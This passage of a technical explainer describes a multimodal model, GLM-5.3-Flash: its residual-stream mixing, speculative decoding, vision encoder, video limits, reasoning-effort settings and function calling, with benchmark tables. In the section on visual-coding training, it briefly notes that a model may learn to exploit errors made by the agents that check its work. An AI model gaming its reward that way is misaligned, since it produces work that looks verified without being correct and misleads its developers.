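$$\bar{x}' = \bar{x} + \bar{w}\,F(X^\top r)$$

and the mixer has dropped out.

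To obtain such a matrix, the software first makes all the entries positive with an exponential. It then divides each column by its sum, divides each row by its sum, and repeats. One round turns

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{into}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.62 & 0.38 \\ 0.29 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows now sum to one, and the columns to 0.90 and 1.10. After a second round, the column sums are within about 1% of one, and the matrix approaches ⅔ on the diagonal and ⅓ elsewhere. This procedure is the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which DeepSeek runs for 20 rounds.

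Twenty rounds do not always bring every column sum close to 1. Yang and Gao (2026), in *mHC-lite*, give a matrix with extremely uneven entries that still has a column sum of 1.92 after 20 rounds. In a 24-layer network they trained, the column sums of the product of all the mixers were off by up to 220%. DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model did better, with a maximum amplification of about 1.6.

The constraint also doesn't stop the streams from becoming alike. If a mixer has 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere, two streams holding 3 and 1 become 2.6 and 1.4, then 2.36 and 1.64. The total stays at 4, but after ten steps the difference has shrunk from 2 to 0.01. To keep its streams distinct, a model must keep its mixers close to the identity matrix, which leaves each stream unchanged.

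### What mHC gains and costs

Xie and colleagues compared three versions of their 27-billion-parameter model. These are five of their eight tests, with scores in per cent.

| Test | One stream | Four streams, unconstrained | Four streams, mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
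| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

mHC beat the single stream on all eight tests and unconstrained mixing on seven. Its final training loss was 0.021 lower than with one stream, and the advantage shrank only slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters.

The main overhead is memory traffic. A straightforward implementation of four streams moves about eleven times as much residual data as a single stream. DeepSeek combined many of the operations and reduced the added training time to 6.7%. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports 7% for models with vectors of 6,144 numbers and 27% for those with 1,024. Flash uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, which is between the two.

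The same study casts doubt on the value of the mixers. Zhang, Qin and colleagues trained 15-billion-parameter models that differed only in their residual paths. The average benchmark score was 52.4 with one stream, 55.0 with mHC, 55.4 with four streams that never mix, and 56.2 with unconstrained mixing. Most of mHC's gain therefore seems to come from the learned read and write weights, and the constraint seems to remove most of the benefit of mixing. In a stress test at ten times the normal learning rate, mHC had huge gradient spikes, while the version without mixing stayed stable.

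The closest available comparison to Flash is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers, the same vector width and four mHC streams. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* that a typical part of this model effectively uses about two of the four streams, and that which two it uses changes with depth. Replacing the mixers with identity matrices raised perplexity by 1.9% when done in the later half of the model, but by 41% in the earlier half.

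This doesn't contradict the 15-billion-parameter experiments, because Zhao and colleagues removed the mixers from a trained model that already depended on them. A model trained without mixers from the start can learn to work without them.

Z.ai has not published a test that isolates the effect of mHC in Flash. Featherless says the company uses mHC for "scaling efficiency", but Z.ai's published ratios concern attention compute and cache size. Judging from the other models, the four streams probably raise Flash's scores by a few points on many benchmarks, but it is unclear whether its mixers contribute much to that gain.

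### Drafting several tokens at once

Processing several tokens of one answer together would save weight reads, as batching does for several users, but the later tokens don't exist yet. Multi-token prediction (MTP) guesses these tokens. Using such guesses to speed up generation is called speculative decoding.

In the usual design, a single MTP layer like Flash's takes the main model's final vector and the newest token and predicts the token after it. Each further run of the layer on its own output drafts another token. vLLM's example settings use three or five draft tokens. For GLM-5, Z.ai trained three MTP layers with shared parameters, which raised the share of correct guesses while using only one layer's memory, according to jianyuh (2026). Z.ai doesn't say whether it trained Flash the same way.

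Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", each word is a token, and the layer drafts "mat and then fell asleep". The main model processes the last "the" and the five drafted words in one pass, predicting the next word at each position. Its predictions match "mat" and "and", but after "and" it predicts "looked" instead of "then". The software keeps the two matching words, replaces "then" with "looked", and discards "fell asleep" because it was drafted to follow "then", so the pass produces three tokens.

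If the model always picks its most likely token, the output is the same as without drafting, apart from rounding differences. When the model samples tokens instead, the software accepts a drafted token $x$ with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$, where $p$ is the main model's probability and $q$ is the drafting layer's. After a rejection, it samples a replacement from a corrected distribution, so the output still follows the main model's probabilities. In vLLM's test on GSM8K, Flash scored 91.4% without drafting and 91.2% with it.

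### From acceptance length to speed-up

The acceptance length is the average number of tokens gained per pass, including the one from the main model. If each drafted token is correct with probability $p$ and the layer drafts $k$ of them, the acceptance length is

$$A = 1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^k$$

With $p = 0.63$, drafting one token gives 1.63 tokens per pass, drafting three gives 2.28 and drafting five gives 2.53. The fourth and fifth drafted tokens together add about a quarter of a token per pass, because they count only if all the earlier ones were correct.

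A pass with drafting also takes longer than an ordinary one. If it takes $c$ times as long, the speed-up is $A/c$. For example, an acceptance length of 2.55 with passes that take 1.5 times as long gives a speed-up of 2.55/1.5 = 1.7.

These numbers are close to those from a real run. *GLM-5.3-Flash running on 2x DGX Spark (sm_121) day-0* describes a 4-bit conversion running on two of Nvidia's small desktop computers, with five drafted tokens and an acceptance length of about 2.55. The table compares the results with those of HelixML, whose server drafted up to five tokens and adjusted the number as it ran.

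| Test | Tokens per second without drafting | With drafting | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DGX Sparks, prose | 14.6 | 19.6 | 1.34 |
| Two DGX Sparks, code | 14.6 | 24.7 | 1.69 |
| Two DGX Sparks, structured text | 14.6 | 30.3 | 2.08 |
| HelixML, one request | 63.7 | 82.8 | 1.30 |
| HelixML, eight requests | 183.8 | 182.1 | 0.99 |

Structured text gains the most, presumably because its brackets, field names and repeated patterns are easy to predict. Averaged over the three kinds of text, a pass on the Sparks took about 103 milliseconds with drafting and 68 without, which gives the factor of 1.5.

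A better drafter speeds up generation by less than its acceptance length suggests. In *GLM-5.3-Flash + DFlash2 on SGLang*, another user reports running Flash on two Sparks with DFlash2, a separate drafting model. For code, acceptance length was between five and six, but speed only doubled, from 14.7 to 29.4 tokens per second. LMSYS (2026) reports acceptance lengths of five or more for GLM-5.2's own MTP layer.

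### When the gain vanishes

Passes take longer because the drafted tokens use different experts. If routing is independent across tokens, six tokens use about 45 of the 288 experts in each layer, compared with 8 for one token. The next table estimates how much weight data a server reads per pass. It assumes five drafted tokens per request and a 4-bit conversion like HelixML's, which keeps everything except the routed experts at 16 bits.

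| Requests running at once | Without drafting | With drafting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 GB | 43 GB | 2.0 |
| 4 | 35 GB | 101 GB | 2.9 |
| 16 | 79 GB | 176 GB | 2.2 |
| 64 | 160 GB | 188 GB | 1.2 |

Drafting speeds up generation only if the acceptance length is higher than the ratio. At an acceptance length of 2.55, the predicted speed-up from the table is about 1.26 for one request, with a small slowdown for four. These predictions fit HelixML's results well, since its limit of four requests at once also applied to the eight-request test. The fit is partly luck, because HelixML doesn't report its acceptance length, and tokens from the same text share more experts than the estimate assumes.

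When a server handles many requests at once, it reads nearly all the experts anyway, so drafted tokens add little memory traffic and drafting can help again until the accelerators have no spare computing capacity. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Speculative Decoding* reports such a gain for earlier models of the series on a large Nvidia GB300 system. At 42 tokens per second per user, the system produced 6,418 tokens per second per chip with MTP and 3,237 without. HelixML's result therefore doesn't show that drafting is useless on a busy server.

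Drafting also takes memory. On HelixML's server, it reduced the slots for KDA states from 543 to 234, because the software must keep extra copies in case the main model rejects a token. Startup took about a minute and a half longer. HelixML left drafting off by default, although it ran each test only once.

SGLang's guide to *GLM-5.3*, whose MTP layer works the same way, recommends five drafting steps for the fastest single answers and one step to balance speed and total output. It also advises watching the acceptance length and shortening the draft when the main model rejects too many tokens.

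## Giving the model images and video

The layers described so far work on vectors of 4,096 numbers, wherever those vectors come from. For text, they come from a table with one row per token. For images and video, a separate network called the vision encoder computes them from the pixels.

### From pixels to vectors

The encoder has 24 layers and about 0.56 billion parameters. Z.ai's documentation doesn't list its dimensions, but Zhipu seems to have used much the same design before. GLM-OCR, a Zhipu model for reading documents, also has a 24-layer encoder, according to its configuration on Hugging Face. That encoder's internal vectors have 1,024 numbers, its patches are 14 × 14 pixels, and it merges them in blocks of 2 × 2.

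In this design, the software first resizes the image so that both sides are multiples of 28 pixels, then cuts it into patches. A matrix turns the colour values of each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The 24 layers process the patches with ordinary full attention, in which every patch attends to every other patch. The encoder then merges the four vectors of each 2 × 2 block into one vector of 4,096 numbers, and a projector adapts it to the language model.

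vcruz305's 16-bit encoder file has 1,128,047,104 bytes, which makes it possible to check whether Flash fits this description.

| Part of the encoder | Calculation | Millions of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Patches to vectors | 2 frames × 3 colours × 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 1.2 |
| Attention, 24 layers | 24 × 4 × 1,024 × 1,024 | 100.7 |
| Feed-forward networks, 24 layers | 24 × 3 × 1,024 × 4,096 | 302.0 |
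| Merging | 4 × 1,024 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Projector | 4,096 × 4,096 + 3 × 4,096 × 10,240 | 142.6 |
| Sum | | 563.2 |

Only the projector's inner width, 10,240, was chosen to make the sum fit. With biases and other small arrays at 32 bits, the total comes within about 21,000 bytes of the real file's size, and the file's index needs roughly that much space. The number of arrays, 348, also matches. Patches of 16 × 16 pixels would require an inner width of 10,210, which is an unlikely choice. The patch and merge sizes are therefore a fairly safe inference, and Flash's configuration file would confirm or correct them.

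According to vLLM, the chat template turns each image into placeholder tokens that follow a start marker. The software needs one placeholder for each vector from the encoder, and it replaces the placeholders' own vectors with the encoder's output. The image then goes through the same 45 layers as the text, including the same routers and experts. OpenMOSE made a smaller version of Flash by deleting experts, which it chose by running chat and code through the model, so the smaller version may have lost experts that are mainly useful for images.

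### The token count of a screenshot

Each merged vector covers 28 × 28 pixels, so an image of height $H$ and width $W$ takes

$$N = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{H}{28}\right) \times \text{round}\!\left(\frac{W}{28}\right)$$

tokens, plus the markers around it. A full-HD screenshot of 1920 × 1080 pixels becomes 1932 × 1092, which is 138 × 78 = 10,764 patches. Merging leaves 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens.

Very large images are scaled down first. Hugging Face's *GLM-4.6V / preprocessor_config.json* sets a limit of 9,633,792 pixels for GLM-4.6V, one of Zhipu's earlier vision models. The setting is called "longest_edge", but according to vLLM's documentation for the GLM-4V code, it limits frames times height times width. A still image counts as two frames, so it can take at most 6,144 tokens. The last row below assumes that Flash has the same limit.

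| Image | Size after resizing | Patches | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small picture, 500 × 500 | 504 × 504 | 1,296 | 324 |
| Screenshot, 1280 × 720 | 1288 × 728 | 4,784 | 1,196 |
| Screenshot, 1920 × 1080 | 1932 × 1092 | 10,764 | 2,691 |
| Phone screenshot, 1170 × 2532 | 1176 × 2520 | 15,120 | 3,780 |
| Screenshot, 3840 × 2160 | 2912 × 1624 | 24,128 | 6,032 |

About 390 full-HD screenshots would fill the context window. The encoder performs roughly 10 trillion multiplications per screenshot, more than half of them to compare patches with each other. The language model then performs about 46 trillion to process the screenshot's 2,691 tokens, so the encoder adds a little under a quarter to the language model's computation.

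Turning an image into a line of tokens loses its two-dimensional layout. In a full-HD screenshot, horizontally adjacent blocks are neighbours in the prompt, but vertically adjacent blocks are 69 tokens apart. vLLM's code for the GLM-4V models compensates by giving the language model three position numbers per token instead of one. Flash's attention layers have no position encoding, so they can't use these numbers. Information about where something is must therefore come mostly from the encoder's vectors and the order of the tokens.

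### Video

SGLang's processor takes two frames from every second of video. Each patch covers the same 14 × 14 pixels in two successive frames, so one second of video produces one grid of tokens, as a single image does. The software also inserts a text timestamp before or after each grid, which lets the model refer to moments in the clip. According to vLLM's documentation, GLM-4V and Flash share this handling.

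A video can take up to 240,000 visual tokens, about 23% of the context window. At full HD, it would reach this limit after 89 seconds. SGLang reduces longer clips to fit. If Flash limits the product of frame count, height and width, as the GLM-4V image code does, a longer clip gets smaller frames. The table shows what would happen to a full-HD video, assuming the software still takes two frames per second.

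| Length of the clip | Tokens per second of video | Approximate frame size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2,691 | 1932 × 1092 |
| 5 minutes | 800 | 1056 × 594 |
| 10 minutes | 400 | 747 × 420 |
| 30 minutes | 133 | 431 × 242 |
| 1 hour | 67 | 305 × 171 |

Subtitles might still be readable in the ten-minute clip, but small text in a one-hour screen recording would be unreadable. The user gets no error message when this happens, so it is safer to cut a long recording into parts and send only the relevant ones.

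The limit is still eight times the one in a Hugging Face processor file for Zhipu's earlier GLM-4.6V, which allows 47.04 million pixels per video, or 30,000 tokens. That file also sets a maximum duration of 300 seconds. If Flash's processor has a similar setting, the frames of longer clips may be further apart in time as well as smaller.

Two frames per second can also be too few. Many transitions in software interfaces last 0.2 or 0.3 seconds, so a whole transition can fall between two frames. In its documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, Z.ai suggests giving the model a screen recording and asking it to reproduce the animations. Slowing the recording to a quarter of its speed first would give the model eight frames for every original second, but the timestamps would be four times too large.

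Flash can't process a video's soundtrack. NVIDIA's catalogue page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, lists text, images and video (mp4, mov or webm) as inputs and only text as output. Z.ai's video-editing example does mention understanding speech and telling speakers apart, but "in an Agent environment", where a separate speech-recognition program can write a transcript. The model can then match the transcript with name tags and faces in the frames. When a user sends a video straight to the model, it receives the speech only if the user includes a transcript. Flash can produce pictures only indirectly, by writing code that draws them.

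### What "native" means

Z.ai calls Flash natively multimodal because the corpus for its base model included images as well as text. The company doesn't say what share of the corpus was images or when in training it added them. NVIDIA's page lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and marks the amounts of image and video data as undisclosed. The mix could be almost anything, and Z.ai could have trained on images from the first step or added them near the end of pre-training.

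It is also unclear whether the encoder was new. It closely matches GLM-OCR's, so Z.ai may have started from an existing encoder and trained it further. Comparing the two encoders' weights, which are public, might show whether one came from the other.

The alternative to native training is to attach a vision encoder to a finished text model. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, did this with GLM-5.2. According to Hugging Face's *GLM-5.2-Vision (NVFP4)*, it took the vision encoder from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and left both that encoder and GLM-5.2 exactly as they were. It trained only a projector between them, which turns four patch vectors of 1,152 numbers each into one vector of 6,144. The projector has

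$$4{,}608 \times 4{,}608 + 4{,}608 \times 6{,}144 \approx 49.5 \text{ million}$$

parameters, less than 0.01% of the model.

This method takes little compute to train and leaves the model's answers to text-only prompts unchanged. But the language model never learns from images, so the projector has to translate each picture into vectors that a text model can already interpret, and details without a good equivalent may be lost. In native training, the error signal can adjust every expert and attention layer to images, though this may use capacity that would otherwise go to text.

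No published experiment compares the two approaches on Flash or GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* describes another such addition, which correctly answered 468 of 900 questions on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images. The footnotes of Flash's model card don't include MMMU, so there is no Flash score to compare with this one.

Z.ai's claim that Flash is the first natively multimodal model applies only to the GLM-5 series. The company had made vision models well before it. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking answering questions about images and video, and GLM-4.6V came later in the same line. Hugging Face's *Glmga* documents another vision model that reuses GLM-4.6V's code and has the same default patch and merge sizes. The word "natively" also excludes any GLM-5 model that gained vision only after its base training. The two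 vision versions of GLM-5.2 don't contradict the claim, since both added vision to a finished text model and neither came from Z.ai.

### Writing, rendering, looking, correcting

Z.ai presents vision mainly as a tool for programming. A text-only model can write a web page and run tests on it, but the tests may all pass while a heading covers the button below it. A model with vision can find such errors from a screenshot. After the model writes the code, a tool runs it and adds a screenshot to the next prompt. The model compares the screenshot with the intended result and changes the code, and the process repeats with a new screenshot.

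Z.ai's documentation gives examples from several fields. For a restaurant scene in the 3D program Blender, the suggested prompt asks for at least four rounds of building, rendering from fixed cameras and refining. Fixed cameras make changes between rounds easier to see. For a mechanical part, the model writes a program that generates the shape, renders it from several angles and compares the pictures with the original drawing. To copy an existing application, the model operates both the original and its copy and looks for differences in behaviour.

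The loop uses up context, but not very quickly. Forty full-HD screenshots take about 108,000 tokens. Cropping each one to the part that changed would greatly reduce this.

Z.ai reports three kinds of training for this:

- It synthesized trajectories, records of a whole task from start to finish, in which the model has to interact with an environment, inspect its own output and improve it.
- For web interfaces, it "explored" reinforcement learning with feedback from the environment, so that the training rewards depend on what happens when the code runs.
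- It used agents to check the results by following the steps that a real user would take.

Training uses these agents because appearance alone is a poor reward. A program that compared a finished page with a reference image pixel by pixel would give a full score to a shop whose checkout button does nothing, while an agent that tried to buy something would notice the fault. But the agent can also make mistakes, and a model in training may learn to exploit them.

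Z.ai doesn't publish the number of trajectories, the reward formula or the error rate of the checking agents. It also doesn't report how much better the code gets when the model can see the result, compared with the same number of attempts without screenshots. That comparison would be the most useful test of the loop, since some of the gain may come from trying again.

### Vision test scores

The vision test in Z.ai's model card is BabyVision, which covers basic visual skills such as telling shapes apart and following lines. vcruz305's copy of the card gives the test settings but no score. Z.ai used a temperature of 1.0 (the normal amount of randomness in picking tokens), a top-p of 0.95 (which excludes the least likely tokens) and a context of up to 164,000 tokens. It also enlarged the images so that their shorter side was at least about 1,500 pixels, and says others did the same for the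 models in the comparison.

A 500 × 500 pixel picture normally takes 324 tokens, but enlarging it to 1500 × 1500 raises that to 2,916. Thin lines and small shapes then spread over more patches, so the encoder has more vectors to describe them, although the enlargement adds no new information. Someone who sends small images without enlarging them may therefore get worse results than Z.ai did.

Flash did less well in an independent evaluation by Roboflow (2026), which makes computer-vision tools. Roboflow tested 73 models on real-world images. In the results of 19 November, Flash came 54th with a score of 55.8%. The top model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, scored 91.0%.

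| Task in Roboflow's evaluation | Flash's score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 84.4% | 40 of 73 |
| Counting | 55.4% | 51 of 73 |
| Reading text, low effort | 55.4% | 48 of 57 |
| Reading text, high effort | 55.3% | 52 of 57 |
| Reasoning, low effort | 51.0% | 49 of 73 |
| Reasoning, high effort | 59.6% | 50 of 60 |
| Object detection | 33.1% | 65 of 73 |

The overall score uses the low-effort results, although Z.ai recommends the highest reasoning effort. Higher effort wouldn't close the gap. It raised the reasoning score by almost nine points, but it left the score for reading text unchanged and increased the time per image from 11 to 24 seconds. Flash's accuracy at transcribing text fell from 81.5% to 72.2%. These numbers come from a single run per task, and Roboflow plans to replace them with results from three runs, so small differences may not last.

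Flash is much better at recognising things than at locating them. It transcribed text fairly well, but scored only 18.6% at low effort and 14.5% at high effort when it had to mark where the text was. Object detection, which also requires coordinates, was its worst task. The lack of position encoding could contribute to this, but the scores don't prove it. Z.ai may have trained less on such tasks, or the model may have learned to write coordinates in a different format from the one Roboflow expected.

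Weak localisation would be a problem when the model operates software, because an agent has to click in the right place. Flash may do better on screenshots, since they differ from photographs and Z.ai trained it on interfaces. A developer who needs exact clicks should test this first, and could give the model the names and positions of buttons as text where the software provides them.

### Text-only servers and long videos

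A server can run Flash correctly but not accept images. vLLM's command builder uses a Rust front end by default, which doesn't support images or video yet, so operators have to select the older Python version. The special expert code that vLLM tested on eight H200s also works only with text, because the servers fail at startup while measuring the encoder's memory use. In llama.cpp, the encoder is a separate download of about 1 GiB.

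The vLLM guide for Huawei's chips, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, allows one image per prompt in all its examples and turns video off. One image is enough to ask about a photograph, but not to compare a design with a screenshot of the result. The limit also stops the visual coding loop after the first screenshot, unless the agent removes each old screenshot before adding a new one.

SGLang requires an additional software package, torchcodec, for video. On AMD's MI355X, SGLang's developers tested text, images and follow-up questions about an image, but not video.

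Long videos can cause a different problem by delaying responses to other users on the server. A video at the token limit contains 960,000 patches. While the encoder processes them, the same GPUs may not be generating tokens for other users, whose answers then pause mid-sentence. The language model does more work on the video than the encoder does, but the server can split that work into chunks and generate tokens for other users in between. The encoder probably processes much more of the video at once, which would also explain the sudden peaks in memory use that SGLang warns about.

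SGLang addresses this by running the encoder as a separate process. In a test with several long videos at once on four GB300s, this reduced the longest observed pause between tokens from 5.53 seconds to 1.79 seconds. Both processes shared the four GPUs, so they still competed for computing time, and the operator had to leave some memory free for the encoder. In its own service, Z.ai runs encoding, prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and can enlarge each group independently.

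## Setting the reasoning effort and calling functions

Before answering a prompt, Flash writes reasoning text in which it can try an approach, check it and start again. Z.ai calls this "thinking" in its settings. Each reasoning token takes as long to generate as an answer token.

Flash's prompt template is a short program, published with the weights, that turns a list of messages into the single text that the model continues. It ends this text with a marker that opens a thinking block, so everything the model writes is reasoning until it closes the block. The server splits the output there. SGLang puts the reasoning in a field named `reasoning_content` and the answer in `content`.

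Z.ai replaced the template shortly after the release. According to a notice on Hugging Face, anyone who downloaded the model before 00:30 Beijing time on 27 August needs to download the template again. One of the changes accidentally removed image support, but the current version includes it.

### Low, high and max

A request sets the effort with the `reasoning_effort` field. The template converts the value into a line in the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the text. The table is based on vLLM's description of the template.

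| Value in the request | Line in the system prompt | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| `low` | Reasoning Effort: Low | simple questions and quick replies |
| `high` | Reasoning Effort: High | a balance of depth and speed |
| `max`, or no value | Reasoning Effort: Max | hard mathematics, planning, agents |
| anything else | Reasoning Effort: Max | – |

The line in the prompt doesn't set a number of tokens, although the model card for *GLM-5.3*, which has the same three levels, describes the setting as control over a "thinking budget". The model presumably learned in post-training to write less after "Low" than after "Max".

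`max_tokens` sets a hard limit on the reasoning and the answer combined. Baidu, which also hosts Flash, recommends at least 2,048 so that the reasoning doesn't use up the whole allowance. One of vLLM's own examples allows only 256 tokens at the default max effort, so the output could easily be cut off before the answer begins.

Changing the effort level in the middle of a conversation, for example from `high` to `low`, makes the server process the whole conversation again. The effort line comes before the conversation, so the server can't reuse its cache when that line changes.

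### Why the instructions conflict

Users can't disable thinking, according to both vLLM and Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*. But SGLang's guide includes instructions for turning it off by passing `"thinking": false` to the template. This shouldn't work, because the template opens the thinking block regardless of its settings. The switch may be left over from earlier models, since a copy of GLM-5.2's template on Hugging Face does check a similar one, `enable_thinking`.

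Setting the old `enable_thinking` switch to false can make GLM-5.3's output worse. A Hugging Face user who tried this reported that the model still reasoned, but that the reasoning now appeared in `content`, as part of the answer. The reply confirmed that the template ignores this switch and that GLM-5.3 has no mode without thinking. The switch probably affected only how vLLM separated the reasoning from the answer.

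Z.ai's API rejects requests to disable thinking in GLM-5.3, and the company advises customers to use `low` instead. Flash takes the same text settings as GLM-5.3, so the same advice should apply.

The hosting company Doubleword lists six reasoning effort levels on its page for *GLM-5.3-Flash*: minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. As Friendli's *How does reasoning_effort work?* explains, a model's template determines which values it accepts. Flash's template has only three, and Doubleword doesn't explain what the other three do. Unless Doubleword converts them first, a customer who asks for `minimal` gets max effort. Sending the same question a few times at `minimal` and `low` and comparing the token counts would show whether this happens.

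Users on Hugging Face report that prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fail with an error when the agent is set to an effort level that Flash doesn't support. They asked for `medium` to be treated as `high` and `xhigh` as `max`. One reply suggests setting the level through the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EFFORT_LEVEL`.

### What more effort costs and gains

Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, ran Flash at max effort. Its page on *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists an average wait of 89 seconds for the first token of the answer. At the measured 52 tokens per second, the model could generate about 4,600 tokens of reasoning in that time.

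Flash took 42.7 minutes per task on the company's set of tests, compared with a median of 13.8 minutes for similar models. It generated 124 million tokens in total, just 17% more than the median of 106 million, so long reasoning explains only a small part of the difference. Most of it must come from slower generation, so a faster server would help more than a lower effort level.

The best test of the trade-off would be Z.ai Code Bench, the company's private set of coding tasks, because Z.ai ran it at several effort levels. Flash scored 29.0 at max, and Z.ai says it beat GLM-5.2 at every level. But the documentation gives the lower-level scores only in a chart. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives token counts for two other models, GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.8, both at max effort. The coding-tool company Verdent also gives them for GLM-5.2.

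| Model | Tasks completed | Output tokens per task | Output tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 34.5% | 75,000 | 217,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.5% | 120,000 | 407,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | 23.4% | 96,000 | 410,000 |

GLM-5.3 completed the most tasks with the fewest tokens, so longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make one model better than another. Within one model, more effort normally helps, but perhaps not by much. AI-Radar reports that GLM-5.2 at `high` kept 98% of its `max` coding score with less than half the tokens. This evidence is weak because it comes from a Reddit user's reading of a graph. If Flash behaves similarly, `high` would be the better default for most work. Anyone with a set of typical tasks can compare the two settings in an afternoon.

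Max effort can also keep the model from finishing. A Hugging Face user posted a competition problem about sums of three cubes on which Flash got stuck reasoning. A reply confirmed the fault, and another user reported that `low` fixed it. The first user suspected IndexPool, the compression of the indexer's keys. That is possible, but someone else described similar trouble at max effort with Kimi K3, which has no indexer. Training that rewards long reasoning could cause the problem in both models.

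### A function call, step by step

A language model can only write text, so to look something up or change something, it writes a request in a fixed format, and the developer's program carries it out. This is called function calling, and the functions are also known as tools.

Suppose a shop's assistant receives a screenshot of an order page and the message "Please open a return for this order." The developer's program sends both to Flash with a description of one tool. In simplified form, the request is

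```json
{
  "model": "glm-5.3-flash",
  "reasoning_effort": "high",
  "content": [
    {"type": "image_url", "image_url": "order_page.png"},
    {"type": "text", "text": "Please open a return for this order."}
  ],
  "tools": [{
    "name": "open_return",
    "description": "Open a return for an order",
    "parameters": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "note": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
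    },
    "required": ["order_id", "note"]
  }]
}
```

The `parameters` and `required` parts are the schema, which defines what a valid call must contain. Here, `note` must be present, but its value can be null, meaning empty.

The template writes the tool description into the prompt, and the vision encoder supplies the screenshot. In its reasoning, Flash reads the order number, 0048213, and notes that the customer gave no reason for the return. In place of an answer, it then writes a call:

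```json
{
  "id": "call_1",
  "name": "open_return",
  "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"0048213\", \"note\": null}"
}
```

Nothing has happened to the order yet. The program has to read the call from the `tool_calls` field, convert `arguments` from a string into data, check it and run its own `open_return` function. It then adds the model's message and the result to the conversation:

```json
{
  "role": "tool",
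  "tool_call_id": "call_1",
  "content": "{\"status\": \"opened\", \"label\": \"R-771\"}"
}
```

The identifier links the result to the call, which is necessary when the model makes several calls at once. The program sends the whole conversation back, and Flash either tells the customer that the return is open or calls another tool. SGLang recommends reading both `content` and `reasoning_content` at this stage, because the model may use either field around a tool call.

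The developer is responsible for checking the arguments. A schema check would catch a missing `note` but not a misread digit in the order number, so the program should also confirm that the order belongs to this customer. Z.ai's guide, *Function Calling*, recommends validation and permission checks, but one of its examples evaluates any formula made up of digits and arithmetic signs. This allows `9**9**9`, a power so large that computing it could freeze the program.

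The guide also says that Z.ai's API supports only the automatic setting for `tool_choice`, so a developer can't force the model to call a tool. The program has to be ready for an ordinary text answer to any request.

### Keeping earlier reasoning

The server doesn't store the conversation between requests, so the program resends the earlier messages each time, including the reasoning. The `clear_thinking` setting controls how much of that reasoning the template passes to the model. The GLM-5.1 template on Hugging Face always keeps reasoning written since the user's latest message, and keeps older reasoning only if `clear_thinking` is false. Flash's template probably follows the same rule.

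Z.ai recommends `false` for Flash, partly because the reasoning contains information that the answers leave out. An agent may rule out two possible causes of a bug before it finds the real one, and then report only that it fixed the bug. If the user asks for a related change and the old reasoning is gone, the agent may investigate the same two causes again.

The other reason is the cache. Suppose one long task fills tokens 5,000 to 100,000 of a conversation. If the template removes that task's reasoning when the next message arrives, the text changes soon after token 5,000, and the server can't reuse the cache beyond that point. The server needs a saved copy of the linear layers' state to reuse even the part before it.

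Agents rely heavily on cached input. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Flash processed about 79 input tokens for every output token, mostly because each step resends the conversation. Reading from the cache costs $0.03 per million tokens, compared with $0.15 for new input.

For the cache to work, the program must return the reasoning complete, unedited and in its original order. It must also set `clear_thinking` explicitly, because Z.ai's standard API removes old reasoning from Flash's conversations by default, while GLM-5.3's published template keeps it. The GLM-5.3 model card recommends removing old reasoning for ordinary chat, where it mostly takes up space.

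The `clear_thinking` setting matters especially for visual coding. Z.ai's guide shows tool results only as text, so a program may send each new screenshot as a user message. If `clear_thinking` is set to true, each of those messages would delete the reasoning from the previous round.

### Tests of tool use

HelixML tested on its own server whether Flash follows the function-calling protocol. A simple addition tool worked, so the company tried five harder cases, one request at a time.

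| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text answer | passed |
| Two required calls at once, streamed | passed |
| A call the model could choose to make, streamed | passed |
| A conversation with earlier reasoning and a tool result | passed |
| A call with a required field that may be null | failed |

In the failed case, the model called the tool in the correct format, but the arguments violated the schema. A field named `note` contained neither null nor the value the test asked for. HelixML repeated the request with deterministic settings and it failed the same way, so random sampling doesn't explain the failure.

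The cause is unknown. HelixML, which was running LibertAI's 4-bit conversion on an experimental build of SGLang, lists the conversion, the model, the template, the parser and the server software as possible causes. Sending the same request to the official 8-bit weights would be a good first test.

The parser is a plausible cause. GLM-5.1's template writes text arguments without quotation marks, so the word "null" and a null value look identical in the model's raw output. The order number "0048213" also looks the same whether it is text or a number, and it would lose its leading zeros if parsed as a number. The parser has to use the schema to tell them apart, and a field that can be either text or null is the hardest case. HelixML didn't publish the faulty value, so this remains a guess. Until someone finds the cause, developers can avoid the problem by making such fields optional instead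 of nullable.

Five cases can reveal a fault but are too few to show how often calls succeed. Larger benchmarks measure whether a model completes whole tasks with tools. Toolathlon Verified covers a wide range of tools, and AutomationBench covers work in online business software. The Flash scores come from the *GLM-5.3-Flash* page on CometAPI, a model marketplace, and the other scores come from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model card.

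| Model | Toolathlon Verified | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.4 | 48.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0 | 48.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 59.9 | 26.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.5 | 46.7 |
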